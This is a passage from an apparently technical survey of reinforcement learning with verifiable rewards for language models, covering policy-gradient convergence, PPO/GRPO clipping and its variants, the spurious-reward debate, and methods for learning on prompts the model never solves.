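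The theorem by Li, Wei and colleagues shows that good starting probabilities at every decision are not enough to guarantee fast learning. They designed this chain to be difficult, however, and the theorem doesn't show that mathematics problems have the same structure. With the natural gradient, the number of updates needed doesn't depend on the number of states. Li and colleagues think this may explain the practical success of PPO, which developed from natural-gradient methods.

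### Committing early to a poor response

That explanation relies on exact gradients, and sampling can reverse the ranking. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, study a tabular policy that samples one action per step and receives a positive reward for every action. They prove that with the plain policy gradient, the probability of falling short of the optimum by more than any fixed amount still goes to zero. But the sampled natural gradient has a positive probability of settling permanently on any action, including the worst.

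The sampled natural gradient adds $\eta R(y)/\pi(y)$ to the score of the sampled action y. This amount is positive even for a poor action. Suppose two actions have rewards of 1 and 0.9, each starts at 50%, and η is 1. If the first sample is the worse action, its probability rises to 86%. A second sample of it raises the probability to 94.5%, and a third to 97.8%. The better action becomes rare so quickly that there is about a 39% chance of never sampling it.

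Mei, Dai and colleagues measure this tendency by the committal rate. If training samples the same action at every step t, the committal rate is the largest power α for which the probability of all other actions shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-\alpha}$. For the plain gradient with two actions, that probability shrinks in proportion to 1/t, so the rate is 1. The sum of 1/t over all steps is infinite, which ensures that the policy eventually samples the other action. For the natural gradient, the probability shrinks exponentially, so the rate is infinite and the total chance of sampling any other action can stay small.

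They also prove that, without outside information about which action is best, any algorithm that learns from its own samples either reaches the optimum with certainty, at a rate no better than 1/t, or converges faster but sometimes fails to reach it.

The theorem excludes rewards of 0, which RLVR usually gives to wrong responses. With those rewards, a sampled natural gradient would never reinforce a wrong response. It could still converge to a common correct response before sampling a rarer one, and the rarer one would be lost even though both earn the same reward.

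Subtracting a baseline from the reward weakens this commitment. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that using the policy's average reward as the baseline can ensure that the sampled natural gradient reaches the optimum. In the example above, the average reward is 0.95 at the start, so sampling the worse action lowers its score. GRPO's group mean has a similar effect, because a group of identical responses produces no update.

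*Beyond variance reduction* (2020) traces the problem to sampling from the policy being trained. It solves this by sampling from a separate policy that gives every action a sufficiently high probability. This is practical when there are only a few actions, but a language model has so many possible responses that any sampling policy must give most of them a tiny probability.

### The base-model barrier

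Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu calculate how much this kind of sampling can achieve for a language model. As in their comparison of outcome and process rewards, each prompt has one correct response of N tokens, the vocabulary has size k, and there is a margin γ between correct and wrong tokens.

Their algorithm samples a response from a sampling policy, which may differ from the policy it trains, and updates the weights only if the response is correct. Suppose that, on a fraction f of prompts, the sampling policy gives the correct response a probability of at least α throughout training. To bring the average error on those prompts down to ε, apart from logarithmic factors, it is enough to make

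$$\frac{1}{f\, \alpha\, \gamma^2\, \varepsilon}$$

updates. The dependence on 1/α is the same as in the wait for a first success. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu count a prompt as within the base model's support if the probability of its correct response is at most polynomially small in N. This definition depends on the length of the response, not on a fixed number of samples. Prompts within the support take a polynomial number of updates.

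To cover the remaining prompts, the algorithm draws half of its responses from the base model and half uniformly at random. The average error over all prompts then falls to ε within about

$$\frac{\min\left(1/L(\varepsilon),\; k^N\right)}{\gamma^2\, \varepsilon}$$

updates, where L(ε) is again the likelihood quantile, which leaves out the hardest fraction ε of prompts.

The barrier appears when the base model comes from supervised training on n labeled examples. Such training can reach an average error of about $1/(\gamma^2 n)$. Below that error, the analysis no longer guarantees that the base model does better than random guessing on the prompts it still gets wrong, so the bound rises to $k^N/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$. Reinforcement learning can improve responses with relatively few attempts on prompts where the base model already has a reasonable chance of being correct, but it may need exponentially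 many attempts to reduce the error much further.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that better algorithms for reinforcement learning or pre-training cannot remove this barrier in the worst case. For any pre-training method that produces such a model, there is a problem on which L(ε) is no better than $k^{-N}$ unless the number of labeled examples is at least of order $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$. With substantially more examples, ordinary supervised training already reduces the error to about ε, leaving little for reinforcement learning to improve.

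These results concern the hardest problems that satisfy the assumptions. A real base model may do far better than random guessing on questions it usually gets wrong, because it has learned grammar, common methods and what plausible answers look like. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also estimated the likelihood quantile of Qwen3-8B and its base model on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. The post-trained model had higher values over most of the range, but both estimates were zero on the hardest problems. As with any run of failures, we can't tell from those zeros whether training made rare successes more likely.

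## Probability-ratio clipping as a limit on raising rare tokens

The growth times calculated so far assume that the algorithm applies every update in full, but PPO and GRPO clip some updates. They remove a token's contribution once the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the model wrote the rollout has moved far enough from 1. A rare token reaches that limit after a very small absolute gain in probability, so clipping is another possible reason why training might fail to make rare responses common.

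### The clipped objective

Sampling is expensive, so training systems usually take several gradient steps on each batch of rollouts. After the first step, the current policy $\pi_\theta$ differs from the policy $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ that wrote the rollouts. The probability ratio measures the difference for each sampled token:

$$r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

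Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed maximizing the following quantity for a token with advantage A, averaged over the sampled tokens:

$$\min\left( r A,\; \mathrm{clip}(r,\, 1-\varepsilon_{\mathrm{low}},\, 1+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{high}})\, A \right)$$

The clip function leaves r unchanged inside the range and replaces it with the nearest limit outside. Schulman and colleagues used the same ε on both sides of 1 and got their best results with ε = 0.2, which gives limits of 0.8 and 1.2.

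If the probability ratio $r$ is outside the clipping range and the clipped term is the minimum, that term is constant and its gradient is zero. Otherwise, the gradient is $r A\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta$, as *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) derives.

| Advantage | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (raises the token) | Gradient remains | Gradient remains | Zero |
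| Negative (lowers the token) | Zero | Gradient remains | Gradient remains |

Clipping removes a token's gradient only after the token's probability ratio has passed a limit in the direction the advantage favors. If other updates have reduced a rewarded token to 70% of its old probability, its gradient still pushes that probability back up.

### What clipping leaves unrestricted

On the first update after sampling, the policy being trained is identical to the policy that generated the samples, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. Clipping therefore never affects a run that takes only one gradient step per batch.

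Clipping also doesn't keep the ratio inside the range. A single step can carry the ratio well past the limit, and updates on other tokens can still move it afterwards. Schulman and colleagues wrote only that clipping "removes the incentive" for moving the ratio further out. Some later papers overstate its effect. *UP* (2026), for example, describes the upper limit as a strict bound on the new probability.

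In the earlier example about prime numbers, the first update raised the probability of the correct response "211" from 1% to 1.64%. That is a ratio of 1.64, but a limit of 1.2 would not have changed the update. A second update on the same eight rollouts raises the probability to 3.6% without clipping, but only to 1.65% with clipping, which removes the effect of the reward for "211". The probability still rises slightly, taking the ratio further past the limit, because the penalties on the two wrong responses still apply.

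A token that appears in no rollout has no term in the objective, so clipping does not apply to its probability ratio. Clipping therefore does not limit increases in the token's probability that come from shared parameters or from penalties on other tokens.

Shared parameters also explain how clipping can affect a response that the algorithm uses only once. In *DAPO*, each batch of 8,192 responses supplies 16 gradient steps of 512 responses each. If a rewarded token in the tenth step has a ratio above the limit, the nine earlier steps must have raised it by training on other responses. Clipping then prevents the token's own reward from raising its probability further.

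### Why rare tokens reach the limit first

With a probability-ratio limit of 1.2, a rewarded token that starts at a probability of 0.01 loses its gradient at 0.012. Clipping never stops a token that starts above 0.833, because its probability would have to exceed 1 to pass the limit. A token that starts at 0.9, for example, would have to reach 1.08.

Measured in log-odds, the difference is smaller but still favors common tokens.

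| Probability when sampled | Probability at which the gradient stops | Gain in log-odds by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.0000012 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 1.79 |
| 0.9 | Never | Unlimited |

Rare tokens also approach the limit in fewer steps. Suppose a tabular policy has two tokens, with probabilities of 1% and 99%. In a small update, rewarding the rare token raises its log-probability about 9,800 times as much as the same reward would raise the common token's. Clipping therefore acts mainly on tokens that had low probability when the model sampled them.

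### The number of rounds to become common

The limit is relative to the policy that wrote the latest batch. Each new round of sampling resets every ratio to 1, and the gains multiply. If a token's probability reaches exactly the upper limit c in each round, then after n rounds

$$p_n = p_0\, c^{\,n}$$

At c = 1.2, a token needs 72 rounds to rise from a probability of one in a million to one half. At c = 1.28, it needs 54. Starting from one in a billion, it needs 110 and 82 rounds respectively. Clipping therefore slows the rise but does not prevent it, and the number of rounds increases only with the logarithm of the token's rarity.

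These counts assume that the model samples the token and receives a reward for it in every round, which is very unlikely at first. If the token starts at a probability of one in a million, the first success takes 62,500 rounds of 16 rollouts, as calculated earlier. If each success then multiplied the probability by exactly 1.2, the waits would total about 375,000 rounds, or about 286,000 if the factor were 1.28. Clipping at 1.2 can thus make the process up to six times as long as it would be if one success were enough to make the response common.

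Clipping restricts a long response less than a single token, because the limit applies to each token separately and the gains multiply. The earlier solution with twenty choices, each with probability 0.3, can become 38 times as likely in one round without any choice's probability ratio exceeding 1.2. Seven such rounds would raise the probability of every choice above 0.9.

### Raising the upper limit

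In their first GRPO runs for *DAPO*, Qiying Yu and colleagues saw entropy fall quickly and the responses in some groups become nearly identical. They suspected that the upper clipping limit was responsible, partly because the tokens it affected had an average probability below 0.2. That figure is weaker evidence than it appears, since tokens with probabilities above 0.833 can't reach the limit and are therefore excluded from the average.

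DAPO's remedy, Clip-Higher, raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 but leaves the lower one at 0.8, because loosening it would let penalties drive the probabilities of rare tokens toward zero. Adding Clip-Higher to the training recipe kept entropy higher and raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 36% to 38%. The entropy result is stronger, since a two-point gain on a benchmark of 30 problems could easily come from variation between training runs.

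Later results with the technique are mixed. *Part I* (2025), which compares common techniques for training reasoning models, found that a higher limit reduced the loss of entropy in instruction-tuned models. It also notes that developers lack guidance on where to set the limit. *What Broke & Why* describes a run in which Clip-Higher delayed entropy collapse but did not prevent it.

Raising the upper limit slightly does little for very rare tokens. With a limit of 1.28, a token that starts at a probability of 0.01 still loses its gradient at 0.0128. *BandPO* (2026) argues that no fixed limit can suit both rare and common tokens. Letting a rare token gain 0.4 in probability would require an ε of about 5. The same ε would allow a token already at 0.8 to gain 4, although it can gain at most 0.2. *BandPO* therefore makes the limits depend on the token's old probability.

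*DCPO* (2025) does something similar. Its upper limit rises as the token's old probability falls, until a fixed cap takes over at an old probability of about 0.002. It also loosens the lower limit, so that a penalized token that started at 0.64 or less keeps its gradient until it has lost half its probability. These changes let the probability of rare tokens rise further but also let penalties remove them faster. *UP* removes the upper bound on positive updates, while *Soft Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) gradually reduces the weight of large ratios instead of cutting them off suddenly.

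### Keeping the gradient of clipped tokens

*MiniMax-M1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model from the company MiniMax, is the most direct report that clipping holds back useful rare tokens. GRPO failed to produce long reasoning in the company's early experiments, and the company used controlled comparisons to identify clipping as the main cause. Words such as "However", "Recheck", "Wait" and "Aha", which often begin a correction or a new approach, had low probabilities in the base model. After the first of the 16 updates on each batch, their probability ratios were often above the limit, and they then contributed nothing to the remaining updates. Raising the limit as in *DAPO* helped less in this setting.

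MiniMax's alternative, called CISPO, caps the weight of a token's gradient but never sets the gradient to zero. For each token it maximizes

$$\mathrm{sg}\left[ \min(r,\, 1+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{high}}) \right] A \, \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where sg means that the algorithm treats the expression in brackets as a constant when it computes the gradient. A rewarded token with a ratio of 1.64 and a cap of 1.2 still has a gradient, with a weight of 1.2. In the example about prime numbers, the second update would then raise "211" to 2.9%, compared with 1.65% under PPO's rule and 3.6% with no cap.

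MiniMax tested CISPO by training Qwen2.5-32B on *DAPO*'s mathematics problems. On AIME 2024, CISPO matched DAPO's accuracy in half as many training steps and outperformed GRPO. CISPO also used DAPO's dynamic sampling and length penalty, so the comparison with DAPO is better evidence about the effect of clipping than the comparison with GRPO. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites a study by Khatri and colleagues, which found that CISPO had the best long-run performance among the algorithms of the preceding year.

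These results show that keeping the gradient can speed up training, but not how much of the gain came from the rare reasoning words. MiniMax also notes that the problem was especially pronounced in its own model, which combines two kinds of attention.

CISPO still multiplies each gradient by the ratio, up to the cap. *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) points out that this weighting is backwards for rewarded tokens, because those that have already gained probability get larger updates than those that have fallen behind. The paper proposes different weights for rewarded and penalized tokens.

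### A ratio for whole responses

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, object to token-level ratios for another reason. The reward belongs to the whole response, and a ratio based on one sampled token is a very noisy correction for a change in the policy. Their algorithm, GSPO, uses the ratio of the response's probabilities, adjusted for its length T:

$$s = \left( \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y \mid x)} \right)^{1/T}$$

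The ratio s is the geometric mean of a response's token ratios. If s for a correct response is above the upper limit, all its tokens lose their gradient. Averaging makes s vary much less than a single token's ratio, so the limits have to be narrow. Zheng and colleagues used 0.9997 and 1.0004, compared with 0.8 and 1.27 for GRPO in the same experiments.

For a response of 1,000 tokens, an s of 1.0004 means the whole response has become about 49% more likely. If one rare token accounted for all of that increase, its probability could rise 49% before clipping began, which is more than GRPO allows. In a response of 10,000 tokens, it could become 55 times as likely. But small increases in many common tokens can also push the response past the limit, so a rare token can lose its gradient before it has become any more likely.

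When Zheng and colleagues trained a model based on Qwen3-30B-A3B, GSPO clipped about 100 times as many tokens as GRPO but reached higher accuracy with the same amount of computation. The share of clipped tokens is therefore a poor measure of how much clipping harms training.

That model is a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the network's many components. After a single update, about 10% of the components that the model selected for the same response had changed. These changes make token ratios fluctuate sharply, so a token can cross the clipping limit without any real progress in learning. Zheng and colleagues did not measure whether GSPO makes rare solutions more common, so their results concern stability and efficiency more than the range of problems a model can solve.

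### How the two limits move entropy

If clipping mainly affects rare tokens, the upper limit should reduce variety, because it removes rewards that would have made those tokens more common. The lower limit should increase variety, because it removes penalties that would have made them rarer. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for a tabular policy in which one token dominates at each position and is too probable to reach the upper limit.

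The condition is realistic for language models. In a Qwen2.5 model with three billion parameters, one token had a probability of at least 70% at 88% of positions before training and at 97% of positions after 360 steps. When Park and colleagues trained a model with random initial weights, whose distribution is nearly uniform, clipping neither raised nor lowered entropy.

They also tested the effect in a real network. After one ordinary update, they made four identical copies of the training state and changed only the clipping rule for the next update. In that single update, the upper limit lowered entropy by about 0.0015 nats and the lower limit raised it by about 0.0006, whether or not the other limit was active. A training run contains many updates.

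Park and colleagues measured the effect on the model's answers in longer runs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct three times with each of three settings and averaged the results over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Clipping | Accuracy of one response | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits (0.8 and 1.2) | 38.0% | 53.5% |
| No upper limit | 38.2% | 58.5% |
| No lower limit | 35.6% | 50.2% |

Removing the upper limit raised pass@32 by five points and hardly changed the accuracy of a single response. The gain was largest on AIME 2024, where pass@32 rose from 26.3% to 38.2%. This is better evidence than the two-point improvement in *DAPO* that the upper limit makes rare successes less frequent. But the comparison is between trained models, so it doesn't establish that removing the limit produced solutions the base model lacked.

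Both measures were lower on average without the lower limit, although the three runs varied by several points. This result also supports the decision in *DAPO* to leave that limit unchanged.

### The dispute over random rewards

Clipping might also favor common behavior when rewards carry no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train models on randomly assigned rewards. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models often gained nothing from random rewards.

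Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping. Random rewards raise and lower each token's probability equally on average, so without clipping their effects should cancel. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which the probability can't reach, so clipping never blocks an increase. Clipping does block further decreases once the probability falls below 0.68, so it can only help the token. A token at 0.01 has no such advantage, because clipping can block its increases as well as its decreases. On this account, clipping strengthened the Qwen model's existing habit of reasoning in the style of computer code, and that habit happened to improve its mathematics.

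Oertell, Zhan and colleagues replied that the effect depends on the algorithm. With random rewards, accuracy stayed flat under RLOO and REBEL, two alternatives to PPO, but could rise or fall considerably under PPO and GRPO. In a simple choice problem with no language model, GRPO favored options that were likely at the start, while plain REINFORCE did not. This is consistent with a bias toward common behavior, but clipping may not be the cause, because GRPO and REINFORCE also differ in other ways.

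In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the explanation by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards several times with and without clipping. Accuracy sometimes declined with clipping and often improved without it, so clipping can't be necessary for the gains.

They also argue that clipping is too weak to matter, since it affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They calculate that the unclipped part of the objective was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This argument is less convincing than the experiment, because under random rewards the unclipped part is noise that averages out to zero, while a small bias in a constant direction adds up over many updates. In their own runs, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it, which shows such a buildup.

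Another explanation is contamination, meaning the model had seen the test problems before. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Chen and colleagues object that a Llama model trained on a stronger model's outputs also improved under random rewards, and suggest that stronger models benefit more. The review leaves the question open.

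None of these explanations requires that random rewards make a rare solution common. According to both Shao and colleagues' account and the contamination account, training brought out something the model already did or knew.

### The case for clipping

Clipping slows the growth of rare tokens, but unclipped updates can ruin a model. Schulman and colleagues compared settings on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs on each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO with the probability ratio clipped at 0.8 and 1.2 averaged 0.82. Without clipping or any other penalty, the average was −0.39, mainly because of a very low score on one task. The policies were small networks trained for many steps on the same data, so the size of the difference may not carry over to language models.

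Similar failures occur in language models. When Chen and colleagues trained the distilled Llama model on random rewards without clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in the first 100 steps. Around step 150, its gradients exploded and accuracy dropped sharply. Park and colleagues' results also varied more between runs when they removed either limit. With both limits, pass@32 on MATH-500 had a standard deviation of 1.2 points across the three runs. Removing the upper limit raised it to 11.3 points, and removing the lower limit raised it to 14.4.

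Clipping reduces this noise but introduces a bias. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) calculates that clipping lowers the variance of the updates but makes them, on average, raise probabilities too little. CISPO instead caps the importance weight, which also limits the noise but still leaves rare tokens some gradient.

The further the policy moves between rounds of sampling, the more a run needs to protect rare tokens from clipping. MiniMax took 16 update steps on each batch, which gave the probability ratios of rare tokens many chances to pass the clipping limit. A developer who samples new rollouts after every step avoids clipping and so keeps the rewards for rare tokens, but has to do much more sampling.

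## Ways to get a learning signal on unsolved prompts

Clipping affects how fast a rewarded response's probability grows, but on some tasks the model never earns a reward. *What Broke & Why* describes a run on a task far too hard for the base model, in which the reward stayed at zero for all 156 steps because every rollout in every group failed.

The argument that an unsolved prompt must stay unsolved depends on four assumptions: the policy never samples a correct response, it learns only from its own responses, all failures earn the same reward, and training on other prompts doesn't help. Researchers have tried to remove each assumption. A successful method is evidence against support preservation only if the model still learns from its own samples.

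### More varied samples

Larger groups help only when successes are not too rare. Raising the temperature needs no extra samples, but it makes both rare tokens and mistakes more likely. Suppose a solution needs one token with a probability of 1% and 100 routine tokens with a probability of 99.9% each. Every position has two options, and a wrong choice ruins the solution. At a temperature of 1, the probability of sampling the solution is 0.9%. At 1.5, the rare token's probability rises to 4.5% and the solution's to 1.6%. If the solution needs 1,000 routine tokens, the same temperature change lowers its probability from 0.37% to 0.0002%.

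Another approach gives rare successes a larger reward. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) trained a model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. They compared the probabilities of sampled correct proofs before and after GRPO training. GRPO raised the probability of the more likely proofs more often, and almost never raised the probability of the least likely ones.

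Their remedy sorts the G rollouts in a group from the most probable (rank 0) to the least probable (rank G−1). A wrong rollout still earns nothing, and a correct one earns

$$1 - 0.25 \cdot \frac{G - \mathrm{rank}}{G}$$

Suppose seven of eight rollouts are correct and the wrong one is the least probable. With ordinary rewards, each correct rollout scores 0.125 above the group mean. With the new reward, the correct rollouts range from 0.012 above the mean for the most probable to 0.199 above it for the least probable.

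The table shows how many of 9,600 theorems each version of the model proved in one pass through the training set, with 32 attempts per theorem.

| Reward | Passes over each batch | KL coefficient | Theorems proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 7,707 |
| Ordinary | 1 | 0.02 | 7,860 |
| Ordinary | 2 | 0.10 | 8,008 |
| Ordinary | 3 | 0.10 | 8,006 |
| Higher for rare proofs | 1 | 0.10 | 8,023 |
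| Higher for rare proofs | 2 | 0.10 | 8,065 |

The best run proved 358 more theorems than the base model, but only 57 more than a run that differed only in its reward. He et al. suggest that extra passes help because common proofs reach the clipping limit first, so later steps mainly affect rare ones. Their measurements also fit a simpler explanation, since with more passes GRPO still favored common proofs but raised the probability of correct proofs more overall.

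The method needs some successes to begin with, because it skips groups in which every rollout fails. An earlier search that used a great deal of compute had already found proofs for most of the theorems. The gain of 3.7 percentage points is also smaller than what the base model can gain from extra attempts. The base model proved 78.3% of 200 held-out theorems with 32 attempts and 83.1% with 128. After a larger training run with the new reward, the model proved 88.8% with 128 attempts, so training made some rare proofs more common. But the model had sampled every proof that received a reward, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when successes never appear.

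Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied that case with a graph puzzle. Each graph has a center with ten branches, and the path from the center to the end of each branch contains ten nodes. The model receives a list of connections and has to write the path from the center to a given endpoint. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with groups of five rollouts, using Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. No rollout succeeded during the run.

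They then tried an objective that counts a set of N responses as successful if at least one is correct, which should encourage variety. The success rate stayed at zero. When nearly every response fails, this objective gives failures a very large weight, and with a weak KL penalty, the model ended up repeating the same characters. Like the shrinkage baseline of Han and colleagues, the objective penalizes failures without identifying a correct response.

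### Responses from outside the policy

A model can learn from a demonstration without first sampling a success. Supervised training raises the log-probability of a given correct response, so the update doesn't shrink when the model rarely writes that response. In the earlier problem with one correct and one wrong response, supervised updates take about 7.4 units of training time to raise the correct response's probability from one in a million to one half, compared with 500,000 for the exact policy gradient.

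Another model can supply the demonstration. In *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models*, Liu, Ram and colleagues (2026) trained groups of two or more models on the same prompts and compared sharing scores with sharing responses.

When two models share only scores, each one trains on its own rollouts but compares them with the rewards of both. Suppose a model fails all five attempts at a prompt while its partner succeeds in two of five. The combined mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each failure has an advantage of −0.5 instead of zero. In the simplest version of the method, the failing model's update is

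$$\frac{1}{5} \sum_{i=1}^{5} (-0.5)\, \nabla \log \pi(y_i \mid x)$$

where $y_1$ to $y_5$ are its own failed responses. The partner's successes change the advantage but add no term for the correct responses. Liu and colleagues prove that the update would be identical if the partner had earned the same rewards with completely different responses. The scores therefore carry no information about how to solve the problem. The theorem concerns only direct effects, and they note that shared parameters and the softmax can still change the probability of a response that the model didn't sample.

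When the models share responses, a model that fails all its attempts also takes a supervised step on one of its partner's correct responses, y*. A small step raises the log-probability of y* by about

$$\eta \lambda\, \| \nabla \log \pi(y^* \mid x) \|^2$$

where λ, the weight of the supervised step, was 0.1 in the experiments. The increase is positive however rare y* is, provided that its probability is above zero and the gradient isn't zero.

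A model could instead treat its partner's responses as extra rollouts in the policy gradient. If the model in training gives a correct response a probability of one in a million and its partner gives it one half, correcting with the importance ratio reduces the response's weight to 0.000002. The expected gradient is then as tiny as it was when the prompt was hard to learn. But leaving out the correction lowered the final accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the MATH benchmark from 69% to 58%.

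Supervised steps on shared responses worked better. Ordinary GRPO improved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by 16.9 percentage points on MATH and its partner, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, by 21.5 points. With shared responses, the gains were 17.9 and 25.3 points. Liu and colleagues ran each configuration once, so the one-point difference for Qwen2.5-Math could easily be due to chance.

Sharing helped with only a few prompts. In a sample of 256 prompts, Qwen2.5-Math failed all five attempts on 70, and its partner had a correct response for nine of those. The shared responses had an average negative log-probability of 0.32 nats per token under Qwen2.5-Math, so it already gave most of their tokens a high probability.

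Imitation can also lower accuracy. In a comparison run, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each model after GRPO training on its partner's successes, including those on prompts the model being tuned could already solve. Accuracy was 8.1 points below GRPO alone for Qwen2.5-Math and 6.9 points below for its partner.

Another way to get a signal is to give the model a hint, which reveals less than a complete response. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes NuRL, which adds a hint to the prompt whenever every rollout fails. With self-generated hints, the share of solvable training problems rose from 66% to 70%, while under GRPO it stayed near 66%. Training with hints from a teacher model brought pass@1024 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 95.2%, compared with 67.2% for the base model and 63.4% for GRPO.

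The GPQA result is weaker evidence than it looks. The questions normally come with four answer options, so random guessing would almost certainly get each one right at least once in 1,024 attempts. If the test used those options, the base model must have chosen a wrong one every time on about a third of the questions. Training could then raise the score just by making the answers more varied.

A partial solution works like a strong hint. In the earlier solution with twenty choices, each with a probability of 0.3, a group of 16 rollouts has almost no chance of success. If the prompt includes the first 18 choices, the chance is 78%. Once the model has learned the last two choices, the prompt can include only the first 17, and so on back to the beginning. This method requires a correct solution, and the model may learn to finish solutions that it still can't begin. Hints have a similar risk.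 If the hint stays in the prompt during the update, training raises the probability of the response given the hint, and the gain can transfer to the original question only through shared parameters.

Success with demonstrations, outside hints or partial solutions does not contradict the claim about on-policy training, because some of the information about the correct response came from outside the policy. It does show that the model could learn the solution and that the obstacle was finding it. Hints that a model writes itself are a borderline case, because whether they contain outside information depends on whether the model sees the correct answer when it writes them.

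### Credit for partial success

A group of the model's own samples with no correct response can still produce an update if some failures get more reward than others. This is easy to arrange in programming tasks, because a program that passes half of its tests can get half the reward.

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this on puzzles adapted from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the colored tape they carry. The model writes each factory as a program in a language the researchers invented, so it can't have seen such programs in pre-training. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept every tape containing a certain sequence of colors. The base model, a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts, and GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward made no progress.

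Rewarding the share of tests passed helped at first, but progress stalled after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs fully correct. Sun and colleagues then continued training the model with the right-or-wrong reward. Fewer than 1% of programs were correct for about 450 more steps, and then the success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

Rare successes could explain both the long plateau and the jump, since a low probability grows slowly at first and then faster. Each step used 768 rollouts, so even a 0.01% success rate would produce a correct program about once every 13 steps.

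This is stronger evidence against a limit than progress with demonstrations, because the model wrote every program it learned from. On-policy training taught the model to reliably solve puzzles that the base model had failed 128 times. However, the base model's success probability may not have been zero. If it failed all 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles, its average success probability could be as high as 0.00023 at 95% confidence. Training with right-or-wrong rewards alone may also still be limited, since GRPO failed here without the warm-up.

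Partial credit is useful only if it leads toward a complete solution. A program can pass many tests with an approach that will never pass them all, which may be why progress stalled. Math problems rarely come with an equivalent set of tests, and Sun and colleagues point out that grading intermediate steps takes a lot of resources.

Some methods estimate partial credit from extra samples instead. VinePPO samples several completions from before and after each step of a response, and credits the step with the change in their success rate. When Prakash and Buvanesh tried it on the ten-branch graphs, every completion failed, so every step got zero credit.

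They also tried progress rewards, a similar method in which a different model writes the completions. With models that could already solve many of the graphs, 50% to 60% of the steps received nonzero credit, but the success rate stayed at zero and many responses degenerated into repetition. They suspect that these models were too different from the one in training. A step may look useful because a stronger model can finish the solution from there, even if the model in training can't.

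Prakash and Buvanesh had to write their own versions of some of these methods, so errors in their code could explain the failures. But all the methods worked on smaller graphs with three branches, where the base model's success rate was about 20%.

### Easier prompts

The model did learn to solve the ten-branch graphs when Prakash and Buvanesh changed the training data. They mixed these graphs with easier ones in equal proportion and trained with Dr. GRPO as before.

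| Easier graphs in the mixture | Did the model learn the ten-branch task? |
|---|---|
| 2 branches, 5 nodes per path | No |
| 5 branches, 2 nodes per path | No |
| 5 branches, 5 nodes per path | Yes |
| All three kinds | Yes |

In the two mixtures that failed, the average reward leveled off at about 0.5 because the model solved only the easier half. On the two-branch graphs, it learned to explore two branches and then answer, which is not enough when there are ten. It solved the graphs with two-node paths by looking up a single connection, so it never needed to backtrack. Prakash and Buvanesh recommend including every available level of difficulty because it is hard to predict which easier problems will help.

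The clearest evidence comes from a model that Prakash and Buvanesh trained only on graphs with five branches and five nodes per path. It solved about 65% of the ten-branch graphs, although it had never sampled a response to one during training. Adding ten-branch graphs to the training data raised this to about 85%. They suggest that the model learns reusable skills, such as following a branch to its end and then backtracking. This transfer is possible because the model uses the same parameters for every graph.

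A prompt on which every sample fails can therefore become solvable through training on other prompts, even with right-or-wrong rewards and no outside responses. But the training set as a whole may still need some prompts that the base model can already solve. Here the base model could solve some of the five-branch graphs, and Prakash and Buvanesh acknowledge that their approach depends on such early successes. If every training prompt had been as hard as the ten-branch graphs, GRPO would have had no learning signal.

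It is less clear how far a model can progress from its early successes. The graph experiments used one small model and an artificial task, and Prakash and Buvanesh do not settle whether the results extend to mathematics or programming. Sun and colleagues tested transfer on a wider range of programming problems. The trained models improved on harder versions of familiar problems and on problems that combined skills learned separately, but still did poorly on problems that required a qualitatively different approach.

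## What measurements show about gained and lost solutions

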